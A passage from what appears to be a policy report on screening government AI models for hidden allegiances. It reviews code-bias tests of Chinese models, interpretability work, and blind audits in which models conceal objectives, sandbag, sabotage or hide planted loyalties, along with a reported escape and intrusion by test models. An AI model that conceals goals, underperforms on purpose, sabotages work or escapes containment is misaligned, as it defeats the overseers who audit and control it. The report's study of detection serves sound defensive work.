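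Even for censorship, a model's country of origin explains only part of its behavior. Kimi K2 Thinking's score was nearly four times as high in Chinese as in English, so an agency that works only in English would see much less censorship. The host may matter too. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers clearly differed from those of the other models, most of which were Western, but those from a version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about sensitive American politics, neither version stood out.

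*Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that other developers who built on Chinese base models struggled to remove the CCP's guidance of public opinion from them.

Neither the censorship nor the vulnerability to hijacking is a hidden allegiance. Anyone can detect the censorship by asking about Tiananmen Square, and the law behind it is public. A model that is easy to hijack will follow instructions planted by anyone, including an enemy of the Chinese government.

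### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

A model that secretly wrote worse code for one government's staff than for everyone else would be much closer to having a hidden allegiance. Each user would get code that seemed to work and would have no reason to compare it with anyone else's. Two American companies have tested for this kind of difference.

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks. The researchers changed only a phrase in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task. The phrase said whom the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan. They ran each task with 121 versions of the prompt, five times each, for 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the full model from its published weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not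 affect the results.

Another language model scored the code for security flaws. It identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy on 85 responses that a human also scored. Random mistakes by the scoring model would make a real difference between groups harder to detect. Its mistakes could create a false difference only if it flagged code more readily for some clients than for others.

About 19 percent of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote were vulnerable when the prompt had no added phrase. The figure rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 percent, but the difference is about 8 percentage points.

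That figure is weak evidence by itself. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, so 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable programs, against about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 independent responses, chance would produce a rise this large in about 1 comparison in 100, and CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the baseline. The overall pattern is more convincing. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several phrases, and the ones it names mention Uyghurs, Tibet and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. One would expect a Chinese model to behave oddly on these subjects.

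In a follow-up test, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur group. It produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page that anyone could open without logging in. When the researchers repeated the request, the site had severe flaws every time. They also asked several times for a football fan club's website, and those versions had flaws too, but much milder ones.

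DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then refused. Nothing outside the weights was filtering its answers, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. The base weights were American, so the behaviour probably came from that training. A buyer who checked only the origin of the base weights would have missed it.

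CrowdStrike suggests that R1's insecure code comes from emergent misalignment, and does not think DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write it. Training R1 to follow the CCP's line may also have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, which then affected unrelated work. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), which summarises CrowdStrike's earlier findings, lists the Islamic State among the groups that received worse code. This fits CrowdStrike's explanation fairly well, because many developers teach their models to distrust terrorist groups. The effect would still harm a Tibetan bank, but without a deliberate cause it does not meet the definition of a hidden allegiance.

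CrowdStrike's choice of phrases also limits the comparison. Most of the political phrases concerned subjects sensitive in China, so the test was far more likely to find triggers in a Chinese model than in an American one. Lawfare considered the concern about Chinese models justified, but noted CrowdStrike's own warning that other models may have different trigger words. CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits when companies worry about AI-written code, though it published its method and the phrases it used.

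### Booz Allen's test of five models

*What's in America's Code?* (May 2026), by the large US government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, tests whether Chinese models write worse code for the American government. It compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. One task was to build an administrator console for managing user accounts, once for an unspecified user and once for a US government agency.

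| Model | Developer | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | No change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −18% |

The Chinese models differed far more from one another than Kimi did from Claude. Kimi also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Booz Allen nevertheless recommended blocking Chinese models by default from government and critical infrastructure. An agency that followed this advice to get safer code would have excluded Kimi despite its score.

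Qwen's result is large enough to deserve a closer look, but Booz Allen's publications do not establish how reliable it is. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports 3,389 test runs, of which only 1,016 were scored for vulnerabilities because of refusals. This leaves about 200 scored runs per model, spread over several tasks and many descriptions of the user. Booz Allen gives no margins of error, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek's 5 percent differs from zero. Refusals may also have skewed the comparison if a model declined different tasks for different users.

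A bigger problem is that Booz Allen published no vulnerability scores for tests in which it told the models that they were working for a restaurant, a football fan club or a Chinese government agency. If Qwen's code also got worse for the Chinese agency, the cause could be that the model writes longer programs for any large organisation. An innocent explanation would be much harder to find if the code got worse only for American agencies.

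Booz Allen used a better control in its tests of refusals. It paired tasks about China with nearly identical ones about Russia, such as building a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and one to detect its Russian counterpart, Cozy Bear. If a model refused only the China version, a general objection to security work for Americans could not explain the refusal. Booz Allen writes in the appendix that the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases", but its chart shows no model with an average refusal rate above 80 percent. Two of the 11 China tasks had no Russia version, including the one Booz Allen uses as its example of a refusal, an app for Chinese whistleblowers.

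Booz Allen's more alarming claim is that some models recognised a sensitive request in their hidden reasoning and then wrote worse code without telling the user, which is harder to notice than a refusal. Its example is MiniMax M2.5, which was given a task involving air defence. The model's reasoning included a rule against helping with military work, but it did the task anyway. The code was unusually poor and tried to load six software packages that did not exist. However, the rule covered all military work and did not mention China, so the example does not show that the model was protecting Chinese interests.

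Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof of intentional flaws and saw no model insert a backdoor. In its press release, Booz Allen (2026) was less careful, announcing that three of the four Chinese models had produced "significantly more vulnerable code" for the US government. That is a strong description of a 5 percent change reported without a margin of error. The company also has a commercial interest in evaluating foreign models. In its report, it calls for more capacity to do this and mentions that it has invested in the tools and expertise.

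Booz Allen's study used the same basic prompt as CrowdStrike's and many of the same political subjects, so it comes close to being a replication. But it tested a later DeepSeek model, and its main figures concern American agencies, while CrowdStrike highlighted effects involving groups the CCP dislikes. Booz Allen reports noticeably more vulnerable code on some subjects sensitive in China but gives no rates, so its results neither confirm nor contradict CrowdStrike's 27.2 percent. It also tested only one American model, too few to show how American models generally behave.

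### Political features inside the models

CrowdStrike and Booz Allen could see that the code a model wrote had changed, but not what inside the model caused the change. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the internal activity of Chinese and American models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can break these lists down into features, recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. A crosscoder learns a common set of features for two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of that set for each model alone, which made it easier to find features the other model lacked.

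They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The features found only in Qwen included one for alignment with the CCP, and those found only in Llama included one for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other countries. To check what the features did, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the models wrote, a technique called steering. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the CCP feature made it produce propaganda, and weakening the feature made it give a more truthful answer. Strengthening the Llama feature turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

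Across 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. Weakening Qwen's feature removed a refusal that ordinary users encounter, so the feature affects the model's normal behaviour. Llama's normal answer was already balanced, and weakening its feature had no clear effect. The experiment shows that Llama can produce American propaganda when someone alters its internal activity, but this is much weaker evidence of a slant in everyday use than the Qwen result.

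The CCP feature appeared every time the researchers trained a crosscoder on the two models, and the American feature appeared in four runs out of five. They also found a CCP feature in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek had built that model by further training Qwen3-8B. Because the two Chinese models share an ancestor, they are not independent evidence about Chinese models in general.

Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political features because of earlier research. They also found an unexpected feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls when the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted material. This suggests a crosscoder can reveal behaviour nobody thought to test for. It also produces many false leads, since most of the features it assigned to only one model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour.

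They make no claim about whether a developer trained the political features in deliberately or the model absorbed them from its data. The method depends on the text that researchers use to train the crosscoder, in this case web pages and chat conversations. If a planted behaviour needed a password that never appeared in that text, the crosscoder would probably have no activity from which to learn the feature.

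## Blind audits: can testing find a planted allegiance?

CAISI, CrowdStrike and Booz Allen each decided in advance what to look for, such as Chinese political narratives or worse code for a Uyghur group. An auditor searching for a hidden allegiance doesn't know in advance which behaviours to look for. Researchers test how well auditors do without that knowledge by running blind audits, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another searches for it without being told what it is. Because the first team knows what it planted, it can count what the second team misses, which nobody can do for the models that governments buy.

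### Four teams and one hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known blind audit in 2025 (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They gave four teams a model that had learned to conceal its objective, which was to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. According to FAI, auditors succeeded only if they had both the model's weights and its training data. The fourth team failed; like most outside auditors, it could only send prompts and read the replies.

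Training can teach a model not to reveal its objective in conversation, but the text that taught it the objective stays in the training data, where an auditor can search for it. An auditor who has the model's weights can also look for patterns in its internal activity that reveal the objective, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with political features.

Anthropic later repeated the exercise with AI agents in place of human teams, since people cannot repeat it once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that tools for reading the model's internal activity and for searching its training data by meaning were key to finding the hidden objective. Even with these tools, a single agent found it in only 13 percent of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings,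 the rate rose to 42 percent. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this exercise to develop the agents.

The planted objective served no person, company or state, so the experiment tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective, not specifically an allegiance. It also included no models without a planted objective, so it could reveal misses but not false positives.

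### Who gets to look inside

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes several levels of access. A black-box auditor sees only a model's outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the architecture and the model's internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code, internal documents and the ability to train the model further. Outside evaluators of the leading developers' models often get only black-box access, and the developer decides whether they get more.

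Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it and can train it further, though the developer usually keeps the training data private. An agency can therefore examine a downloaded DeepSeek or Qwen model more thoroughly than a hosted American one, unless the American developer cooperates. A rule that favours American models could leave the agency using models it is less able to inspect.

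### Audits with innocent models

The UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic added innocent models to a later game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors examined five models, two of which were sandbagging, or scoring worse on some tests than they could have. To mislead the auditors, the opposing team also gave models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

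In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read the models' internal activity but not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly, catching one of the two sandbaggers but flagging all three innocent models. One of their four flags was right, compared with two in five if they had flagged every model.

The auditors had relied too heavily on transcripts and prompting, which made innocent models with planted odd habits look suspicious. Probes, simple detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, did better. They correctly flagged one sandbagger (a model that deliberately underperforms) but also raised false alarms over the planted habits. Like polygraph examiners, the auditors had trouble distinguishing unusual reactions from evidence of guilt.

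In the second phase, the auditors could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect, and they advise developers to train it away without waiting for proof.

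That advice is harder to apply to an allegiance. The training worked only with examples from the test on which the model was underperforming, and an unidentified allegiance has no equivalent set of correct answers. FAI reports that in the 2024 experiment with date-triggered backdoors, simple attempts to remove the trigger failed and led the models to hide their reasoning.

Auditors did much better against models that made no attempt to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. Three of the five models sabotaged Anthropic's work and two were benign. A researcher working with an automated agent identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against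 the other two, but software dropped it when summarising about 2,100 transcripts. In one transcript, the model's written reasoning mentioned its "actual hidden goal", which a competent saboteur would leave out.

### AuditBench and its successors

These exercises used one model or a handful of them, too few to give reliable success rates. AuditBench provides 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. The main set uses Meta's Llama 3.3. One of the behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which comes close to a hidden allegiance. An AI agent investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools and makes ten guesses at the end of each attempt. The attempt succeeds if any guess is right.

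| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Needs the weights? | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Openings that the model's answer must begin with | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from a separate automated audit | No | 30.9% |
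| A way to push the model's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the model out of its role as an assistant, in which it had learned to conceal the planted behaviour. One such behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

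The tools that read or alter internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools. This seems to contradict the 2025 result, but none of AuditBench's 13 sets of tools let the agent search the training data, which had been very useful in the earlier exercise. The agent also used some tools badly. When the researchers pushed models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false confessions.

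Results depended heavily on how well the models had learned to hide the behaviour. On the hardest group, agents succeeded in 22.2 percent of attempts on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, so a stronger one might do better, though a stronger target might also hide more.

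In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues reached 59 percent on AuditBench. They trained hundreds of versions of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that makes such versions describe what they have learned. They give 53 percent for the next-best tool, but AuditBench's own figure is 58, so their lead may be only one percentage point. They also tested the add-on with a replica of the model from the 2025 experiment. The model described 16 of its 52 planted behaviours with the add-on and 2 without it, but never mentioned the objective behind them. An auditor could similarly learn that a model argues against several arms sales without working out which government benefits.

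These success rates overstate what an agency could achieve. Nobody would tell the agency which of the ten guesses was right, and the agent would produce ten guesses about a clean model too. AuditBench contains no clean models, so it estimates how often audits catch a planted behaviour but not how often they wrongly flag a clean model. An agency would need both figures to calculate what share of its flags would be right.

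The rates may not apply to other kinds of behaviour either. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent found planted racial biases more often than gender biases, and age biases least often. Its success was closely related to how readily a model put its bias into words. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results also vary with how researchers trained the test models, and that it is unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours would find natural ones.

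### Knowing whom to suspect

Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that black-box audits usually missed a planted loyalty even when the auditor knew whom it served, and rarely found it otherwise.

Other research suggests it helps to know what to look for. When researchers told one of Anthropic's agents which behaviour to test for, it built a test that separated models with the behaviour from those without it in 88 percent of runs. Testing for a known behaviour is easier than searching for an unknown objective, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 13 and 42 percent.

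In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe a newer way to test for a suspected behaviour. They briefly train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour while allowing only a small share of the model's adjustable numbers to change. A model that already has the behaviour learns to show it faster than one that lacks it. The method can't tell the two apart if so many numbers can change that every model learns the behaviour, or so few that none does.

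The researchers first tried this method on five models with hidden behaviours, each paired with a clean counterpart. Ten standard prompting attacks could not tell the models in a pair apart, but training 5 percent of the parameters did so for all five pairs. The method also worked on Alibaba's Qwen3.6, which sometimes pretends to have run code, though nobody is known to have planted that behaviour. After training limited to 5 percent of the parameters, Qwen3.6 pretended to have run code 64 percent as much as after full training. Angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which a large search had not found in the model, stayed at zero.

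The auditor's examples only need to be related to the hidden behaviour, so a rough suspicion may be enough. In principle, an auditor could train a model on answers that openly favour Russia, then on answers that favour China, and see which it learns faster. Kane and colleagues did not test this. They tested their method on seven of AuditBench's behaviours, but not the preference for Russia, and they have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

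A model's country of origin could help an auditor choose which principals to test for. Suppose there are 20 possible principals and 50 situations in which a loyalty might appear. That makes 1,000 combinations, each needing many test conversations. Narrowing the principals to four leaves 200. Lamerton and Roger likewise recommend starting with the candidates that a realistic threat makes most likely. For a DeepSeek model, these would include the Chinese state and the company itself. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a secret loyalty is easier to defend against than misbehaviour that serves nobody, because it has a specific principal. If officials use origin only to choose tests, a wrong guess wastes some testing time but does not exclude a sound model.

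Origin can also suggest the wrong principal. Lamerton and Roger work outside China and built their test models on Alibaba's Qwen weights, so the publisher's country did not indicate the loyalty they planted. A rule against Chinese ancestry would have excluded the models, but for a reason unrelated to that loyalty. AuditBench's preference for Russia is in an American model, where an auditor who tested only for American principals would miss it. As Mayfield reasoned in Hawaii in 1943, an adversary who knows which group officials suspect can use someone else. Auditors would therefore need to test every model for some principals that its origin does not suggest.

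### Outsiders and insiders

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an imagined attack in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers break into an American AI company, learn how it filters its training data and fill public code repositories with text that will pass the filter. The company's next coding model adds subtle flaws to software, but only to software it identifies as American. The company takes nine months to notice, and during that time the model would have passed a screen by country of origin.

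Parts of this scenario have already happened on a smaller scale, when Pliny's planted text affected a DeepSeek model without any break-in. Size does not seem to protect a model, since Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour faster from small amounts of poisoned data. But an outsider cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne are also unsure whether poisoning public text could produce a sophisticated loyalty or only a simple backdoor. Access to the training data would help an auditor, though not always. In one experiment they cite, a language model given exact details of how an attack worked still could not filter out the poisoned examples.

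Insiders have better access and may act on their own behalf. Junior engineers work directly with the data and the weights, and one might have a grievance or work for a foreign intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a chief executive who uses a secretly loyal model to influence policy and public debate. An executive can pass off unusual access as business and may be able to influence internal reviews. An audit by the developer's own staff is therefore a weak check on the people who run the company, even though those staff have the fullest access.

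### Who would look for loyalty to the government?

Government auditors could check for loyalty to a developer. FAI argues that the executive branch has good reason to do so, and equally good reason to look for loyalty to foreign states, but little incentive to look for models that favour the executive branch itself.

According to FAI, an administration would not need to ask for such a model, because companies that depend on officials learn to anticipate what those officials want. The access that lets an evaluator check a model also creates an opportunity to influence it. FAI compares this with the Biden White House pressing social media companies to remove posts during the pandemic. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure had been lawful. In a more recent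 dispute, the Pentagon pressured Anthropic, which refused to give way.

FAI wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, either in Congress's Government Accountability Office or in a new body with similar protection. It would have legal authority to test the models that government uses, including ordinary commercial ones. It would report to Congress and publish its results where possible. In another version of the commentary, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest a team in an existing congressional agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on technical questions.

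FAI gives no example of a model that secretly favours an American administration, so its argument depends on incentives. It also overstates the secrecy of current testing by calling the executive branch's evaluations classified, since CAISI has published several. Congress might not want to look very hard either when the president's party holds the majority, but a body that reports publicly to both parties would still be harder to silence than an office inside the administration.

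FAI wants independent researchers to start auditing commercial models now, before Congress acts, but most of them would have only black-box access, like the team that failed in 2025. FAI also hopes that companies will welcome audits because audits would let them truthfully tell officials that nobody can insert a loyalty undetected. No company can truthfully say that yet. On AuditBench, an agent with the best tools and ten guesses still misses the planted behaviour in about two attempts out of five.

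## How far the comparison between people and AI models holds

Audits still miss so much that officials often have to decide about a model without knowing what its weights contain, just as loyalty boards had to judge people without knowing their intentions. The table compares the cases and counts people as false positives if officials or courts later released, reinstated or acquitted them, although none of those outcomes proves loyalty.

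| Case | Marker | What it stood for | Known false positives | Known misses | Chance to answer | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese Americans, 1942–45 | Ancestry, then schooling, savings and answers on a form | Readiness to spy or commit sabotage for Japan | Over 6,000 people flagged, then released without incident | White agents of Japan | None before removal, some hearings later | A list of named individuals |
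| Fort Monmouth, 1953–58 | Friends, college and politics, and often being Jewish | Work for Soviet intelligence | 40 of 42 suspended employees | Coplon and Weisband, elsewhere in government | Hearings without the accusers | Conduct guidelines and wider rights to cross-examine |
| Qian Xuesen, 1950–55 | Alleged party membership, a planned trip to China | Communist allegiance | Probably Qian, since nothing shows that he spied | Not applicable | Immigration proceedings | Nothing, as he left for China |
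| China Initiative, 2018–22 | Links to China | Spying and theft of secrets | Gang Chen and Anming Hu, among others | Not measured | Criminal courts | A strategy covering several countries |
| Huawei in Britain, 2010–20 | Chinese origin | Spying or sabotage for China | None established | None known | Seats on the Oversight Board | Inspection, then removal from 5G |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | Location and Chinese law | Chinese access to data, possible malware | Unknown | Unknown | No public record of a reply | Still in force |
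| Anthropic, 2026 | Contract terms and public criticism | Unreliable or sabotaged models | Courts disagree | None known | Lawsuits after the designation | Partly in force |

Anthropic's case involves no marker of origin, but it shows the same law applied to an American company.

Officials learned of many mistakes about people by letting them out of a camp or back into a laboratory and seeing that no harm followed. It is harder to learn that excluding a model was a mistake. Private companies still use DeepSeek's models, but a hidden allegiance might harm only government users, so the companies' experience is weak evidence about whether the models are safe for government use.

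### Where a model differs from a person

Judging people by their ancestry is unfair even when ancestry carries some information, because they did not choose it and cannot change it. A model has no such claim to fair treatment. If DHS is wrong about DeepSeek, the company loses some sales and agencies lose a cheap tool. Private businesses and individuals in the United States can still use DeepSeek under the order, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Companies do have legal rights, as Anthropic's lawsuits show, and excluding a company can put its staff out of work, but these losses are much smaller than years in a camp.

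Origin is also a better marker for a model than for a person. Ancestry does not make anyone loyal to a country, but a developer directly shapes a model's behaviour and can do so on purpose. Chinese law can compel the developer to help the state, whereas the Japanese government had no such power over a Nisei farmer in California. The closest human parallel is an engineer who could be pressured through threats to her mother in Beijing, and even she can refuse or report the threat. However, a downloaded model is more stable than an employee, because its weights stay the same unless someone changes them, while a cleared official can change sides years later for money or under pressure.

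Unlike an interviewer questioning a person, testers can copy a model, clear the last question from its context and ask again with one phrase changed, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1. But copying also spreads any planted behaviour to every agency that installs the model, whereas a spy usually works in one office.

The biggest gap in the comparison is that historians can name real Soviet spies, while no public case confirms that a state planted an allegiance in a named Chinese open-weight model. In July, Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, wrote that no solid evidence had ever established the fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), which summarises reporting by Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World, gave the same account in August. The security company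 HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no backdoor specific to any country, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*

These findings are only mildly reassuring, because auditors often miss behaviours that other researchers have planted. To calculate a false-positive rate, someone would have to know which of the screened models were sound. Every exclusion of a Chinese model for suspected hidden allegiance would be a mistake if no Chinese developer has planted anything, and correct if the Chinese government has secretly ordered all of them to, and the public evidence rules out neither possibility.

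### Old errors in new cases

Some mistakes of Cold War loyalty checks can also be made with AI models, such as judging a whole group by a few members. Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* reported that after Booz Allen published its tests of four Chinese models, an expert named Olejnik said there was not enough evidence to generalise to Chinese models as a class. *Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, from the security vendor F5 Labs, found that resistance to attack varied significantly by model, version and month.

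Judging a model by its ancestors has the same weakness. Albergotti describes an experiment in which CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a student model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. A DeepSeek model answered a question about detention camps for Uyghurs by saying there was no evidence that they existed. The student answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of similar questions, one about China and one that did not mention it, and found that the censorship had not carried over. But CTGT tested only one teacher and one student, and CrowdStrike found that insecure code did carry over to a Llama model trained on R1's answers. So an agency has to test a descendant whether or not its parent behaved well.

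Supplier screening, like Cold War loyalty checks, can also rest on secret evidence. The council that reviews suspect suppliers can rely on nonpublic information (Inside Government Contracts), and the public entry for Acronis gives the basis for its exclusion only as information relayed to the company (Mondaq). DHS was more open about DeepSeek, citing the company's privacy policy and a House committee's report in footnotes (Bot Mutiny). But the department disclosed its July order only in October, so outsiders could not check its reasoning for about three months (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*).

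Officials need less secrecy when screening an open-weight model than when screening a person. The FBI withheld informants' names partly so that it could keep using the informants. If officials found a prompt that triggered hidden behavior in a DeepSeek model, they could publish it, and anyone with the weights could test it. They might reasonably wait while agencies removed the model, since publishing the prompt would also show attackers how to trigger the behavior.

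Screening only foreign AI models will miss foreign influence on domestic ones, so an agency cannot avoid Beijing's slant just by buying American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American models, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, report six studies showing that governments' control of the media already affects models' answers through the training data. This influence is not a hidden allegiance unless someone meant to cause it in the model.

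Suspicion of a country's products can also spread to its people. US officials had considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, according to a report by The Information cited in Just Security. The industry objected, and an executive order in June 2026 did not include the idea. The bar would have applied to foreign citizens, not to Americans of Chinese descent, but would have affected many Chinese researchers. In one survey, 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China. Worry about planted allegiances could revive the proposal, because insiders are best placed to plant them in a model.

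Vetting such employees could also bring back secret evidence. California law gives job applicants the right to request a copy of certain background reports, but Tom Lyons, a counterintelligence specialist, told a Senate committee that employers should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the applicant. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. A researcher who lost access that way would be in much the same position as William Greene, the engineer at a navy contractor who never saw the informants' statements against him.

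### When exclusion is worth its cost

An agency can set out its choice as a simple rule. Let q be the chance that a model has a hidden allegiance, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of doing without the model. The agency should exclude the model if

q × L > c

Suppose q is 1 percent, L is $1 billion and c is $5 million. The expected loss from using the model is $10 million, which is more than c, so the agency should exclude the model. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured q for any real model.

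An audit can change the answer. Let m be the share of hidden allegiances that the audit misses, and assume for now that it never flags a sound model. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden allegiance falls to

q × m / (q × m + 1 − q)

The next table applies this to several audits. The two rows for AuditBench use miss rates from Sheshadri and colleagues.

| Audit that found nothing | Share missed | Remaining chance | Expected loss | Choice |
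|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | – | 1% | 10 | Exclude |
| Assumed good audit | 25% | 0.25% | 2.5 | Use |
| AuditBench, best tool | 42% | 0.42% | 4.2 | Use |
| AuditBench, ordinary chat | 64.5% | 0.65% | 6.5 | Exclude |
| Assumed poor audit | 98% | 0.98% | 9.8 | Exclude |

With these numbers, an audit has to catch about half of all hidden allegiances before a clean result should change the decision. AuditBench's best tool barely reaches that rate, and its result is inflated because it was allowed ten guesses for every model. An agency would need a stricter standard for calling a model suspicious, so its audit would miss more hidden allegiances.

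False alarms also make a pass less reassuring, because when an audit flags many sound models, sound models make up a smaller share of those that pass. With AuditBench's best tool, the choice switches back to exclusion once the audit wrongly flags more than about 16 percent of sound models. AuditBench includes no sound models, so its results cannot show whether the tool stays below that rate.

The answer also depends heavily on the first guess at q. At 0.4 percent, the agency could use the model without an audit. At 5 percent, the agency should exclude the model even if it passes the audit that misses a quarter of cases, because the expected loss would still be 13. Two officials who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions because one trusts Chinese developers more than the other.

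As written, the rule is biased towards exclusion because it assumes the replacement is perfectly loyal. If the replacement has a 0.6 percent chance of a hidden allegiance of its own, switching cuts the expected loss from 10 to 6, and the saving of 4 does not cover the cost of 5. An agency should compare the two models' risks, which requires testing the American one too.

Officials can also reduce L. Britain did this by keeping Huawei out of the core of its 5G networks. An agency could let a model summarise public documents but not write code for the agency's systems. If that reduced L from 1,000 to 100, the expected loss would be 1 and the agency could use the model unaudited. Bot Mutiny reports that DHS encouraged agencies to monitor their network traffic and flag unusual activity until they had removed DeepSeek. Such monitoring would also help against a disloyal American model.

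A model can suddenly become harder to do without. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the American model-sharing company. Hugging Face first asked American models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defending against an attack from launching one. It then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that a ban on Chinese models would have denied the company this defence. American developers could make such a ban less harmful by giving verified defenders models with looser safeguards. Replacing an American model also takes time. The US government allowed six months to phase out Claude, according to National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*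 (2026).

Applied to people, the rule leaves out the harm to someone who is wrongly excluded, because c covers only what the agency loses. If H is that harm, the agency should exclude a person only if

q × L > c + (1 − q) × H

With the same numbers as before, a harm of only 6 reverses the decision, because the right-hand side is about 10.9. Many people would object to weighing the harm like this, because they think a citizen has a right not to be judged by ancestry, whatever the result of the calculation. For a model, H is close to zero, so the simpler rule is nearly adequate.

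### The best case for origin rules

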